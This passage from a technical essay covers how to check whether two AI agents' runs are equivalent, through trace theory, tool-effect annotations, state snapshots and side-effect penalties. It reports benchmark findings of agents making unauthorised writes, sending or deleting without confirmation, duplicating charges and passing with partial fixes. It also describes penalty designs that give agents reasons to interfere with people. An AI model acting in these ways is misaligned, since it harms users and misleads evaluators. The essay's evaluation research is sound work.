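where u and v are any sequences of actions. Two sequences are equivalent if we can turn one into the other by swapping independent neighbours as often as necessary. A Mazurkiewicz trace is a whole class of equivalent sequences, so despite its name it is a set of traces in the ordinary sense.

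Take two reads and one email. Let *r* stand for looking up the customer, *s* for opening the invoice and *m* for sending the email. If each happens once, there are six possible orders, and the independence relation determines how many of them count as different:

| Independent pairs | Orders that count as the same |
|---|---|
| r and s | rsm = srm; mrs = msr; rms and smr each stand alone |
| r and s, s and m | rsm = srm = rms; smr = msr = mrs |
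| All three pairs | All six orders |

The reads are independent because neither changes anything. If the email uses the address from the customer record and the amount from the invoice, it depends on both reads, and the first row applies. Similarly, the charge in the billing example depends on both reads, so the old and new assistants are equivalent. The second row would apply if the agent opened the invoice for an unrelated reason.

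*A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (Leucker, 2025) defines the same equivalence in a way that is easier to check. Two sequences are equivalent if, for every group of mutually dependent actions, they become identical when we erase all other actions. In the first row, the groups of more than one action are {r, m} and {s, m}. Both rsm and srm reduce to rm and sm, so they are equivalent. The sequence rms reduces to rm and ms, so it is equivalent to neither. Because every action depends on itself, the test also compares how often each action occurs, so a trace with two emails is never equivalent to a trace with one.

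The harder problem is choosing the independence relation. Mazurkiewicz's intuition was that actions are independent if they act on separate resources. Earnshaw, Nester and Román (2025), in *Resourceful traces for commuting processes*, argue that this treats two kinds of resource as one. The first is a shared device, such as a printer or a database. The order of two print jobs matters if they share a printer, but not if they use separate ones. The second is something one action produces and another uses, such as the document to be printed. Opening an invoice and sending an email may not involve a shared device, but the email still needs the amount from the invoice. If we checked only for shared devices, we would accept an agent that wrote the email before it had read how much the customer had paid.

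Both kinds together still miss some cases. Suppose *r* checks whether the customer has opted out of email. The message uses nothing from the record, and the check uses a different service, so *r* and *m* look independent. But an agent that sends the email before checking has broken a rule that an agent that checks first has kept. We have to declare such pairs dependent by hand.

### When independence depends on the state

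Leucker describes independence as a static notion: two actions either are or aren't independent, whatever the state. A bank account shows why this can fail. Suppose the balance is 100 euros, the bank refuses overdrafts, and an agent requests withdrawals of 60 and 50. The bank allows whichever withdrawal comes first and refuses the other, so the final balance is 40 euros if the 60 comes first and 50 euros if the 50 does.

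With 200 euros in the account, both withdrawals succeed in either order and leave 90. The order matters only if the balance is at least 60 and less than 110. With 110 or more, both succeed, and below 60 the larger one fails whichever comes first.

Monteiros de Andrade and Santos da Cruz state a theorem that if every pair of actions in the independence relation gives the same result in both orders, then all the sequences in a class have the same result. If we treat each tool call as a function from one state to the next, the pairs have to meet this condition in every state that the run might reach. The two withdrawals fail this condition when the balance is 100 euros, so declaring them independent would put runs with different final balances in the same class.

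The safe choice is to treat all withdrawals from one account as dependent. The comparison will then report some harmless differences, such as the same two withdrawals made in a different order from a balance of 200. If the trace records the balance, we could allow the order to change only when the balance is at least 110. This is more precise, but it depends on the recorded balance being correct, and another program might have withdrawn money between the two calls.

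Two calls can commute in their effect on the final state and still show the agent different results depending on their order. Depositing 10 and 20 into an account that holds 100 gives 130 in either order. But if the bank returns the new balance after each deposit, the agent sees 110 after the first deposit in one order and 120 in the other, and may act on that balance.

### How AgentLens matches the actions of coding agents

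Coding agents are harder to compare than billing assistants because they can find and fix the same bug using different search commands and working in different files and line ranges. In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) present a system for deciding when such actions are the same. They apply it to runs of OpenHands, a coding agent platform, on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs that uses tests to check fixes.

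AgentLens has a registry that puts each tool in a category and specifies what to compare for that category. For reads and edits it is the file path, for searches the query, and for terminal calls the command. AgentLens then tries four rules in order, and the first one that applies decides the match and the confidence attached to it:

| Two actions match if they have | Confidence | A difference this can hide |
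|---|---|---|
| Identical content, by hash | 1.0 | The same action at another point in the run |
| The same function, class or module as their target | 0.90 | Two different edits to one function |
| Line ranges in one file that overlap by at least 30% | 0.80–0.95 | Lines that only one agent read or changed |
| Terminal commands of the same type, with word overlap above 0.5 | 0.70–0.85 | A different target, such as another folder |

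The word overlap of two commands is the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words across the two. If we split at the spaces, "rm -r -f logs/old" and "rm -r -f logs/new" share three of five words, which gives 0.6. These commands delete different folders, so word overlap is suitable for comparing how agents work but not for comparing what they did to the files. The same goes for matching edits by the function they change, because one edit might fix the function while the other breaks it.

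AgentLens can also fall back on a language model to judge ambiguous cases, but Sahoo and colleagues disabled this throughout so that others could reproduce their results. This seems right for a reference comparison, since a model could judge the same pair differently on two occasions and so add differences that don't come from the systems being compared.

Under the overlap rule, if one agent reads lines 1 to 100, a second reads 51 to 150 and a third reads 101 to 200, the second matches both of the others, but the first and third don't match because they have no line in common. Matching is therefore not an equivalence relation, and groups built from such matches can depend on which pair we compare first. Rewriting each trace in a standard form and checking whether the results are identical avoids this, because two traces that are each identical to a third are also identical to each other.

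AgentLens uses the matches to merge several successful runs of a task into a graph of known-good paths, and scores other runs against it. It also labels each action by its purpose, because the same call can serve different purposes. Reading a test file is exploration before any edit, but may be verification afterwards. Sahoo and colleagues found that labelling terminal commands by tool name alone put 70–80% of the steps in their graphs into one category. On 200 actions labelled by five software engineers and two language models, their own labelling rules agreed with the consensus label 93.8% of the time.

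Sahoo and colleagues classed 122 of 1,136 passing runs (10.7%), from eight models on 47 tasks, as "Lucky Passes", which reached a working fix through a poor process. In 42 of these the agent kept making similar attempts until one worked. In 41 it wrote a partial fix that passed because the tests did not cover the rest, and in 19 it made a small change and never checked it. The share of passing runs that were lucky ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 77.3% of its runs, but 18.7% of those passes were lucky.

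The label "lucky" is too broad for this group. A run counts as lucky if its score falls below a fixed threshold, and the score partly measures resemblance to other successful runs. Sahoo and colleagues describe 15 of the 122 as valid solutions that took an unusual approach. Without those, the share is about 9.4%. The 41 partial fixes also pose a different problem from the repeated attempts. Better tests would reveal the partial fixes without anyone looking at the trace, but an agent that stumbled on a complete fix may leave exactly the same files as one that found it methodically.

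### Tools that declare their effects

So far we have assumed that someone knows which tools write and which calls can safely repeat. A developer can instead ask each tool's author to declare this. In the Model Context Protocol, a server offers tools that a language model can call, and Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies that each has a unique name and metadata describing its schema. The author can also attach four yes-or-no annotations:

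| Annotation | What "true" means | Default | Use in comparing traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not change its environment | False | Separates reads from writes |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something instead of only adding | True | Marks writes that need a strict comparison |
| idempotentHint | Calling it again with the same arguments is safe | False | Suggests which repeated calls we can ignore |
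| openWorldHint | It deals with an open world of external entities | True | Marks calls that may reach outside a test environment |

By default, we should treat a tool without annotations as one that writes, may destroy something, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. The maintainers say in a blog post for Model Context Protocol (2026) that many servers ship without annotations and that clients, the programs that connect agents to servers, vary in how strictly they follow these defaults.

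How far a client may trust the annotations depends on who runs the server. Under the November 2025 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025), a client should consider them untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. In March 2026, the maintainers wrote that clients *must* do so. The documentation of the protocol's C# library, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, adds that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers. These rules are needed because a server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files.

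During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created the protocol, asked how a client could use a flag it cannot trust. One answer is that a company running its own servers can trust its own annotations. The maintainers also suggest using annotations as one of several inputs to a policy, and relying on access controls and sandboxes for guarantees. When comparing agents, we can also test the annotations. If a supposedly read-only tool changes the state of a test environment, its annotation is wrong, but a tool that changes nothing in a thousand calls may still change something when given a different input.

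Even accurate annotations apply to a tool rather than a particular call, so a general "run command" tool gets the same label whether the command lists files or deletes them. A Model Context Protocol interest group is considering whether the protocol should include annotations made at runtime or attached to a tool's responses.

The idempotence hint is also not enough to show that a repeated call can be ignored. Suppose an agent sets a customer's address to Paris, then to Rome, then to Paris again. Setting an address is idempotent, but deleting the last call would leave the address set to Rome. We can drop a repeat only if nothing changed the same record in between, and none of the four annotations specifies which records a tool touches.

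*Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) adds this missing information in EffectWorld, a simulated office with 18 tools for contacts, a calendar, email and tasks. Each tool has a declared footprint, which lists the resources it reads and writes. For example, the tool that updates an event reads and writes that event, while the search tool reads all events. We can derive an independence relation from these footprints, because two calls can swap if neither writes anything that the other reads or writes. This rule conservatively treats two withdrawals as dependent, since both write the balance. It does not account for the email tool's opt-out check unless someone adds the customer's preferences to that tool's footprint.

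EffectWorld also classifies effects by their consequences. Sending an email only adds a message to a mailbox, but Kovalenko and Redchych class it as destructive because the message can't be taken back once the recipient has read it.

### Whether agents act on these effects

Kovalenko and Redchych call a trace effect-safe if the user confirmed every destructive call beforehand, the agent never repeated a non-idempotent write, and the agent read the relevant state before each write. A program can check all three conditions by replaying the calls against the declarations. The system prompt contains these rules, but on one set of test tasks the base model still deleted or sent something without confirmation 94 times.

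Training raised the success rate of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 53% to 99% on tasks like those in training and from 74% to 83% in an online shop whose tools it had never seen. Models normally see only a tool's name, description and parameters. A model trained that way learned to ask for confirmation before calling particular tools, but did so much less often with new tools. Adding the annotations to the descriptions improved confirmation on unseen tools only slightly.

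Kovalenko and Redchych tested small models in a simulated world they designed, so the results may not apply to the strongest agents. But they cite Li (2026), who found that frontier agents repeated a write in 56–74% of episodes where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice. They also cite Trofimov and Novikov (2026), who found in a census of 98,291 tools that annotations are widespread but too coarse to specify what a call does.

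If an agent's caution depends on a tool's name, renaming the tool can change what the agent does. For example, an assistant that used to ask before charging a card might stop asking. It is reasonable to ignore the names when we match charge_card with create_payment in two calls that have already happened, but a company that renames the tool can't assume the agent will make the same calls afterwards.

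## Comparing the state that each run leaves behind

Matching two agents' tool calls takes many rules, any of which can be wrong. We can avoid most of these rules by comparing what the calls changed instead of the calls themselves. It then doesn't matter whether a tool is named charge_card or create_payment, as long as both leave the same rows in the payment records.

### Reset, run, snapshot, compare

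The procedure has four steps:

1. Reset the environment to a fixed starting state, with nothing left over from earlier runs.
2. Run the agent until it stops.
3. Take a snapshot, which is a copy of the parts of the environment that the comparison covers.
4. Compare the snapshot with the expected state, or "golden state", field by field.

Someone can write the golden state by hand, or a program can make the correct calls from the same starting state and save the result, as in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026). When comparing a new agent with a reference system, we can use the state the reference system left as the golden state, provided it did the task correctly.

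Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, define the comparison formally. They test agents on copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar, and store the contents of each service in database tables. If *Before* and *After* are the sets of rows in a table before and after the run, the changes are

Added = After \ Before

Deleted = Before \ After

Modified = {(x, x′) : x and x′ have the same key, and x ≠ x′}

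Here \ means "except for", and a key is an identifier that a row keeps when its contents change. We have to pair rows by key first, or an edited row will also count as one deletion and one addition. Each task lists the changes it expects. For the billing task, these could be one new payment of 40 euros by the customer and one new email to her. Assistant B fails because it added two payments.

*AgentSkiller* (2026) also compares changes instead of complete final states, so that randomly generated identifiers are less likely to cause false mismatches. New rows can still contain such identifiers, which need to be replaced with placeholders, as in traces.

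Thinkingbox, the benchmark of 507 business workflows from *One Success Isn't Reliability*, illustrates the whole procedure. Every attempt gets its own isolated copy of the backend. Even the largest backend has only 231 rows in 30 tables, so comparing everything takes little compute. The test runner first compares hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the data. If the hashes of the final database and the golden state differ, the runner lists the fields that differ. Reviewers also check that each test fails an agent that does nothing, since a carelessly written golden state could match the starting state.

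The paper applied three weaker checks to 79,853 runs, from 12 models, that had failed the benchmark's own tests. Each check adds a condition to the one before:

| Weaker check | Failed runs that would pass it |
|---|---|
| The run ends with a reply that marks the task as done and asks no question | 84.9% |
| The agent also made at least one write | 80.9% |
| The last tool response also contains no explicit error | 67.2% |

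In the same failed runs, the database comparison found a wrong value in 78%, something extra in 43% and something missing in 25%. These percentages overlap because one run can have several faults. The table is based on the assumption that the benchmark's verdicts are correct, so it can't show how often the golden state itself is wrong.

Thinkingbox allows only one golden state per task and excludes workflows with several defensible outcomes, which often occur in real work. A company might accept either a refund or a replacement for a broken lamp, so two agents could both be right without being equivalent. In 477 of the cases, the test also ignores the final message, so an agent that makes the right change but misreports it still passes.

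A snapshot may also be incomplete. *VeriEvolve* (2026) reports that its snapshots of PostgreSQL, a database system, leave out some kinds of object and parts of large tables. For Notion, a workspace for shared documents, it reports that changes in how the service saves a page can alter the state that the test reads. Pysklo and colleagues leave notifications out of their copies of the services because the agent can't see them, although the people who receive them can. Some effects also appear only after the snapshot, such as an email scheduled for the next morning.

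### Replacing state changes with text

In *STAGE-Claw*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how scores change when nobody checks the real state. Their benchmark has 40 tasks that use real applications for email, calendars, reminders and notes. Before accepting a task, a checking agent builds the task's environment twice from scratch and compares the snapshots to make sure that every run will start from the same state. After each run, a program scores the final state out of 100.

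Liang and colleagues rewrote the tasks so that agents described the changes in text instead of making them. Both models they tested scored higher when describing the changes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score rose from 59.78 to 66.71, and Qwen3.5-Plus's rose from 59.74 to 64.57.

Liang and colleagues conclude that checking only the output can overestimate an agent's performance. They traced the gap in scores to causes in 23 of the 80 combinations of model and task. In seven, the original run had failed to execute properly, and the text version scored 77 points higher on average. In 13, the agent's output looked better than the state it had produced, which added 14 points on average. The other three had different errors and scored slightly lower with text.

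I would be cautious about the size of this effect.

The text version is also an easier task, because an agent can describe a calendar entry without getting the calendar to accept it. The numbers also look noisy. The 23 combinations with a known cause gained about 710 points in total, but if the averages cover all 40 tasks, all 80 combinations together gained only about 470. The other 57 must then have lost an average of about four points each.

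Results from the main benchmark also support checking real state. Across 11 models, 95% of the runs that did not pass had a missing, incomplete or misdirected write to a real application.

### Specifying what stays the same

Suppose the golden state for the billing task lists only one new payment and one new email. An agent could produce both, delete another customer's record, and still pass. To catch the deletion, the golden state also has to specify what should stay the same.

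This is a version of the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). To prove that one person could phone another, they had to assume that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With m actions and n facts, they might need m × n such statements. It would be impractical to write "charging Ana's card does not change Ben's address" for every pair of customers.

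Agent benchmarks deal with the problem in two main ways. *Δτ-Bench* (2026) requires only that the agent's changes cover the required ones:

Required changes ⊆ Agent's changes

AgentSkiller also requires the necessary changes and allows other valid ones. Coverage doesn't penalize an agent for harmless extras, such as saving a draft. But assistant B passes, because its two charges and refund include the one charge that the task required.

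Pysklo and colleagues use a stricter rule, which they call a closed-world invariant. Every change must match an expected change or affect only fields that the task explicitly ignores, such as the time of the last update. Any other insertion, deletion or edit fails the run. This single default replaces all the statements about Ben's address, but it also fails an agent for a harmless change that the task's author forgot to exempt.

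A checker whose default is too weak can accept bad results for a long time before anyone notices. In one development run of *VeriEvolve*, an automatically generated checker accepted a state with eleven extra placeholder files, and an external check then rejected that state. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) acknowledges that its tests check only whether the requested state exists, so an agent that also creates a second record still passes. Its researchers therefore audited every state-changing request in 5,825 runs. Such an audit shows what the agents requested and how the platform replied, but misses changes the platform made afterwards under its own rules.

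Programmers solved a similar problem for functions. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a function that changes existing objects needs a "modifies" clause that lists them. The verifier rejects the function if it might change any other existing object. A billing function whose clause lists only Ana's account could not change Ben's address. However, the clause does not restrict objects that the function creates. That is sensible for temporary data in a program's memory, but an agent's unwanted changes are often new objects, such as a second payment or an extra email, so a "modifies" clause for agents has to limit creation as well.

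Separation logic, a system for proving facts about programs that change memory, goes further. O'Hearn, Reynolds and Yang (2001) present its frame rule in *Local Reasoning about Programs that Alter Data Structures*:

If {P} C {Q}, then {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}

The first part means that if P holds before the program C runs, C runs without a memory error, and Q holds if it finishes. The star means that two conditions hold for separate parts of memory. The rule therefore allows us to prove something about the small part of memory that C uses and conclude that any separate part, R, stays as it was. (C must also not assign to any variable that R mentions.)

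The rule works because a program that touched memory outside P would not satisfy the first condition. We have no such assurance about an agent that can access the whole customer database, however well it behaves in tests. If its credentials work only for Ana's records, we have much better grounds for treating everyone else's records as R. Without that restriction, a snapshot can show only that the other records stayed the same in that run.

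### Subtracting authorised writes from executed writes

SABench, the benchmark from *Task Success Is Not Enough*, applies a closed-world rule to the agent's writes instead of the final state. It defines collateral damage, CD, as

CD(τ) = set(W(τ)) \ (Aₑ ∪ Aᵢ)

where τ is the trace, W(τ) is the sequence of successful writes in it, Aₑ contains the writes that the user explicitly authorised, and Aᵢ contains those that the benchmark allows by implication. The only implied permission is to mark an email as read if the agent also does something else with it, such as replying. Before subtracting, a program reduces each write to its tool, action, target and changed fields, and whether anyone outside the workspace can see it.

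The formula uses sets, so it ignores how often a write occurs. If assistant B's two charges are identical in this reduced form, the authorisation for the first also covers the second, and only the refund counts as collateral damage. To catch exact duplicates, we would have to compare the number of copies of each write with the number authorised.

The program checks whether the agent met the user's goal by replaying the agent's writes in order on a copy of the starting state and testing the result. The replay is deterministic and uses no language model, so anyone with the trace can reproduce the verdict without a live environment. The method works only if the trace contains every write.

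In one task, the agent has to respond to a client's urgent email complaining about an API timeout. The authorised set contains one write, a reply to that email. The starting state also includes an internal ticket about the same complaint. Four of the 11 models replied and then added a comment to the ticket. The replay confirms that they met the goal, and the subtraction leaves the comment as collateral damage.

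SABench ran 11 models once on each of its 201 tasks, for a total of 2,211 runs. Unauthorised writes occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of runs that met the goal. But most of the 12.8% comes from the 45 ambiguous tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, and two emails match. The agent should ask which one the user means, so no writes are authorised. The task also has no goal conditions, so every run meets the goal automatically. An agent that guesses is therefore recorded as both meeting the goal and causing collateral damage.

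Such guesses account for 192 of the 252 runs that met the goal with an unauthorised write. Excluding the ambiguous tasks leaves 60 such runs out of 1,477, or 4.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.2% to 6.4%. This is the better estimate of how often an agent does what the user asked but also makes a change the user didn't authorise.

The differences between models matter more for claims of equivalence, because models with nearly the same success rate can differ widely in how often they make unauthorised writes. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal in 87.6% and 88.1% of runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised writes in 23.9% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate of unauthorised writes, at 5.5%, partly because it often did too little. On tasks that weren't ambiguous, it ended 17.3% of its runs with an unnecessary question and no writes, more than any other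 model.

SABench runs each model only once per task, so it cannot distinguish an agent that always oversteps on a task from one that does so half the time. Its confidence intervals cover uncertainty about the choice of tasks, but not variation between repeated runs.

People can also disagree about which writes are authorised. Three people who didn't know SABench's verdicts judged 106 writes, and they reached no clear majority on 28 of the writes. The majority agreed with SABench on 72 of the other 78. SABench had flagged the remaining six, but the majority considered them authorised, so the benchmark is probably somewhat strict. If it counted only writes that outsiders can see, the overall rate would fall from 15.2% to 7.6%, although large differences between models would remain.

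### Final states or whole paths

Researchers disagree about whether the steps an agent takes should count if the final state is right. Pysklo and colleagues argue for grading the state. An agent can often do a task in several good ways, and a test that expects one sequence of calls will fail the others. A matching sequence also doesn't guarantee that the intended change took place.

In *CORE*, Michelakis, Hadjiyiannis and Stamoulis (2025) argue for grading an agent's whole sequence of actions. In one of their examples, an agent transfers funds incorrectly and then reverses the transfer. The final balance is correct, but if the network or the model's API had failed between the two calls, the mistaken transfer would have stood. Comparing final balances will never reveal this risk in a test where nothing fails.

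CORE represents each task as a finite automaton, a diagram of positions connected by the calls that are allowed at each point. It counts any other call as harmful. CORE then removes repeated or read-only calls that don't advance the task and compares the remaining path x with each correct path y:

Path correctness = 1 − 2L / (|x| + |y| + L)

Here |x| and |y| are the lengths of the paths, and L is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The agent's score is based on the closest correct path. Suppose the correct path is a single transfer, and the agent makes a wrong transfer, reverses it and then makes the right one. The lengths are 3 and 1, and L is 2, so the score is 1 − 4/6, or about 0.33, even though a check of the final balances would give the agent a perfect score.

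In CORE's legal compliance tasks, agents passed a final-state check every time, but their average path correctness was 0.41. One prompt told the agent to check whether a policy was part of the terms of service and, if so, to enforce it. An agent skipped the check and enforced the policy. The final state was right, but an agent that always skips the check will also enforce policies that aren't in the terms.

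These scores don't measure danger directly. A call with one wrong argument counts as a complete mismatch, and a valid path that the task doesn't list can score badly. Michelakis and colleagues tested mostly small models, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest agents of 2026.

A snapshot that includes the transaction history would show that an agent made a wrong transfer and later reversed it, but it would not show a mistake that the correction overwrites, as in an address field. We can also test for the danger of such mistakes more directly by interrupting runs between calls and comparing the states. An agent that makes a wrong transfer before reversing it would sometimes leave the money in the wrong account, while one that makes the right transfer first would not.

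A grader can check the path an agent takes without requiring one exact sequence. According to *From Evidence to Action* (2026), the ToolSandbox benchmark scores intermediate states and constraints on their order, which leaves the agent free to choose the rest. The paper also distinguishes between looking something up before acting and looking up the right thing. A rule that only requires the agent to open some invoice before charging someone will accept a run in which it opens Ben's invoice and then charges Ana.

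A strict comparison of final states, combined with a short list of required orderings, avoids most of the problems of comparing only final states or full sequences of tool calls. It allows different routes to the same result but still fails an agent that skips a compulsory check.

### Measuring the size of a difference

A closed-world rule treats an extra comment on a ticket and a deleted archive alike, because both are unexpected changes. Before language model agents became common, AI safety researchers proposed ways to measure how much a change matters. They wanted to train agents to avoid side effects that nobody had thought to forbid, so they subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward, the number that training is meant to increase.

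Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) proposed relative reachability in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*. The idea is to penalise an agent for making other states harder to reach:

d(s, b) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)

Here s is the current state, b is the baseline state we compare it with, and S is the set of all possible states. The sum runs over each state x in S. R(s, x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. It is 1 if the agent is already at x, falls with every step needed, and is 0 if x is out of reach. Taking the maximum with zero means only losses count, so an agent isn't penalised for making a state easier to reach.

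Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) compare what an agent could achieve instead of which states it could reach. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, the penalty for taking action a in state s is

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Each i is an auxiliary goal, which the agent isn't pursuing. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well it could do on that goal after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Because of the absolute value, gains count as well as losses, so the penalty also discourages an agent from acquiring abilities it doesn't need. The full method divides this sum by a scaling factor and multiplies it by a chosen weight before subtracting it from the reward.

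Suppose a user asks an agent to free some disk space, and the agent can either archive a folder of old invoices or delete it. The folder can then be in place, archived or deleted. The agent can restore the folder from the archive but can't recover it once deleted, and it can delete the folder whether or not it is archived. Suppose also that reachability falls by 10% for each step.

If the baseline is the folder left in place, archiving reduces the reachability of only that state, from 1 to 0.9, so the penalty is 0.1/3, or about 0.03. Deleting the folder makes both the original and archived states unreachable, with losses of 1 and 0.9, so the penalty is 1.9/3, or about 0.63.

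For attainable utility preservation, take two auxiliary goals, reading an old invoice and uploading a large video, and again subtract 10% for each preparatory step:

| Action | Reading an invoice | Uploading a video | Penalty before scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Archive the folder | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Delete the folder | 0 | 1 | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 |

Both measures rank deletion as much worse than archiving, although a plain comparison shows that the folder has left its original place in both cases. We could also use relative reachability to compare two agents, with the state that the reference system left as the baseline. If the reference system archived the folder and its replacement deleted it, the penalty is 0.63. If the reference system deleted it and the replacement archived it, the penalty is only 0.03. Like refinement, this comparison depends on which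 system is the reference, which helps us tell whether a replacement does more lasting damage.

### Choosing a baseline

In the folder example nothing changes unless the agent acts, so the choice of baseline makes no difference. In a shared environment it does:

| Baseline | The current state is compared with | Known problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The state before the run | The agent may interfere with other people's changes |
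| Inaction | The state that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start | The agent may undo its own useful work |
| Stepwise inaction | The state that would exist if the agent had done nothing at the latest step | The agent gets no credit for repairing earlier mistakes |

A penalty measured against the starting state counts every change during the run, including changes the agent didn't cause. If an accountant deletes old invoices, as the law requires, the agent's penalty rises, so the agent has a reason to stop the accountant.

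The inaction baseline removes this incentive but creates another, known as offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a vase on a conveyor belt that will fall off and break unless the agent removes it. The agent gets its reward for removing the vase, and can then reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. The incentive is stronger with measures that count states becoming easier to reach, since saving a vase makes very few states harder to reach.

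Stepwise inaction avoids this. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so putting it back counts as a new change. Attainable utility preservation uses this baseline. But damage may not appear within a single step, so the comparison may have to project the results of both acting and doing nothing further into the future.

Stepwise inaction can also penalise useful repairs. After assistant B's second charge, doing nothing would leave the customer 40 euros short. The refund changes what she can do with her money, so a measure that counts gains could penalise the refund as well as the mistaken charge. With the inaction baseline, the refund would reduce the penalty. Undoing the rescue of a vase and refunding a mistaken charge both reverse an earlier action, so we can't tell which is good without knowing what the user wanted.

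### Later work on side effects

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested attainable utility preservation in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. With a single randomly generated auxiliary goal, their agents completed the task and avoided many side effects. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna and colleagues rewarded agents for remaining able to do possible future tasks. They used a baseline policy to exclude tasks that would have become impossible anyway, and proved that in deterministic environments this removes the incentive to interfere with others.

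Office software raises problems that these small worlds largely avoid. Nobody can list every possible state of a mail server, so we would have to choose a sample of states or goals, and the penalty would depend on that choice. If the storage service logs every action forever, archiving the folder becomes irreversible, because the agent cannot remove the log entry. Sending a receipt is irreversible for the same reason, even though the user asked for it. We would have to decide which parts of the state to ignore before using either measure.

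SABench and Agent-Diff both use explicit lists of what an agent may change instead of such a distance. SABench adds only whether outsiders can see an unauthorised write. A list is easier to audit than a distance because a reviewer can object to a particular entry. But a company that wants to tolerate stray comments and forbid deleted archives still has to rank those differences itself.

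## Effects that cannot be seen when the comparison is made

A snapshot contains only the effects that have already happened. If a payment request is still on its way when we take the snapshot, the snapshot will not show that a charge is coming.

This can happen after a timeout. Suppose an agent asks a payment service to charge a card and gets an error after thirty seconds without a response. The request may have been lost before it reached the service. The service may have charged the card, but its confirmation never arrived. Or the request may be in a queue and will go through in another minute. The agent sees the same error in all three cases. Other errors can be just as uninformative. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers that a request that returns a 500 error may still have had side effects.

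Jiapeng Li of Microsoft, in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, lists five hidden outcomes of a write:

| Outcome | What happened | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The service never carried out the write | Timeout or error |
| Committed | The service carried it out, but the acknowledgement was lost | Timeout or error |
| Late | The request is still in flight and will go through later | Timeout |
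| Partial | The service carried out only part of a batch | Timeout |
| Duplicated | The network delivered the request twice and the service carried out both copies | Success |

Checking the records after a timeout may not show whether the charge went through, because many services are eventually consistent, which means that a new record takes a while to show up. For example, a sent email might be missing from the Sent folder for two minutes.

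Li calls two outcomes s and s′ *observation-equivalent* for a response o if

P(o | s) = P(o | s′)

and every read made before the write's effect becomes visible returns the same result under both. After a timeout, the absent, committed and late outcomes are observation-equivalent.

Observation equivalence concerns whether one agent can tell apart two things that may have happened to its request, whereas program equivalence concerns whether an observer can tell two agents apart. Observation equivalence is also temporary. If the service has charged the card and its records are up to date, the agent will see the charge when it first checks them.

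### Why reading back is not enough

Reading back works if the write has already gone through and the records are current. Li proves that it can't always work if a request may arrive late and nobody knows how late.

An agent sends a write that has a new effect each time the service receives it, such as a charge without an idempotency key, and the write times out at time t₀. In one possible world the request was lost, and in the other it goes through at t₀ + δ. Records lag behind writes by λ. The agent can follow any policy that depends only on what it observes. Suppose that this policy always completes the task within time T in the world where the request was lost.

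1. If the request was lost, the agent can complete the task only by sending it again, so it must do this by t₀ + T.
2. If the request is late, every read returns the same result as in the other world until t₀ + δ + λ. When δ is greater than T + λ, the agent has therefore seen exactly the same things up to the moment when it would send the request again.
3. The agent sends it again in this world too. The original then goes through as well, and the customer has paid twice.

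For example, if an agent always sends a lost charge again within five minutes, and the records lag by two minutes, an original that takes more than seven minutes will cause a duplicate. (The argument also covers shorter delays. Anything over three minutes is enough, because the original would still be invisible after five.)

The proof makes no assumption about how capable the agent is, so it holds for better models too. But an agent can avoid the duplicate if it is willing to leave the task unfinished and ask a person or report that the outcome is unknown. A known limit Δ on how late a request can arrive also solves the problem, because the agent can wait until t₀ + Δ + λ and then read. Li notes that few services document such a limit. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) treats this limit and the visibility delay as separate parts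 of a tool's contract, which is what the service guarantees about its writes and reads. They need to be separate because a query can return the correct current number of charges before an older request has arrived.

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, credit Li's proof and give a rule for judging a single retry. The retry is justified if a valid key protects it, or if, in every world consistent with what the agent has seen, the original attempt has ended without an effect and cannot have one later. They test an agent by replaying its decision in each of those worlds. An unprotected retry after an empty read leaves one effect if the original failed, but two if the original was still in flight or had succeeded but was not yet visible. A test suite that simulates only failed requests would always count this retry as correct.

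### How an idempotency key removes the problem

An idempotency key is an identifier that the agent sends with a write so that the service carries it out at most once, even if the agent repeats the request. Suppose the agent attaches the key "invoice-1207" to its charge. After the timeout, it can send the same request again without finding out what happened to the first. If the original was lost, the second request makes the charge. If the service has already charged the card, it returns the original result. If the original arrives after the second request, the service recognises the key and does nothing.

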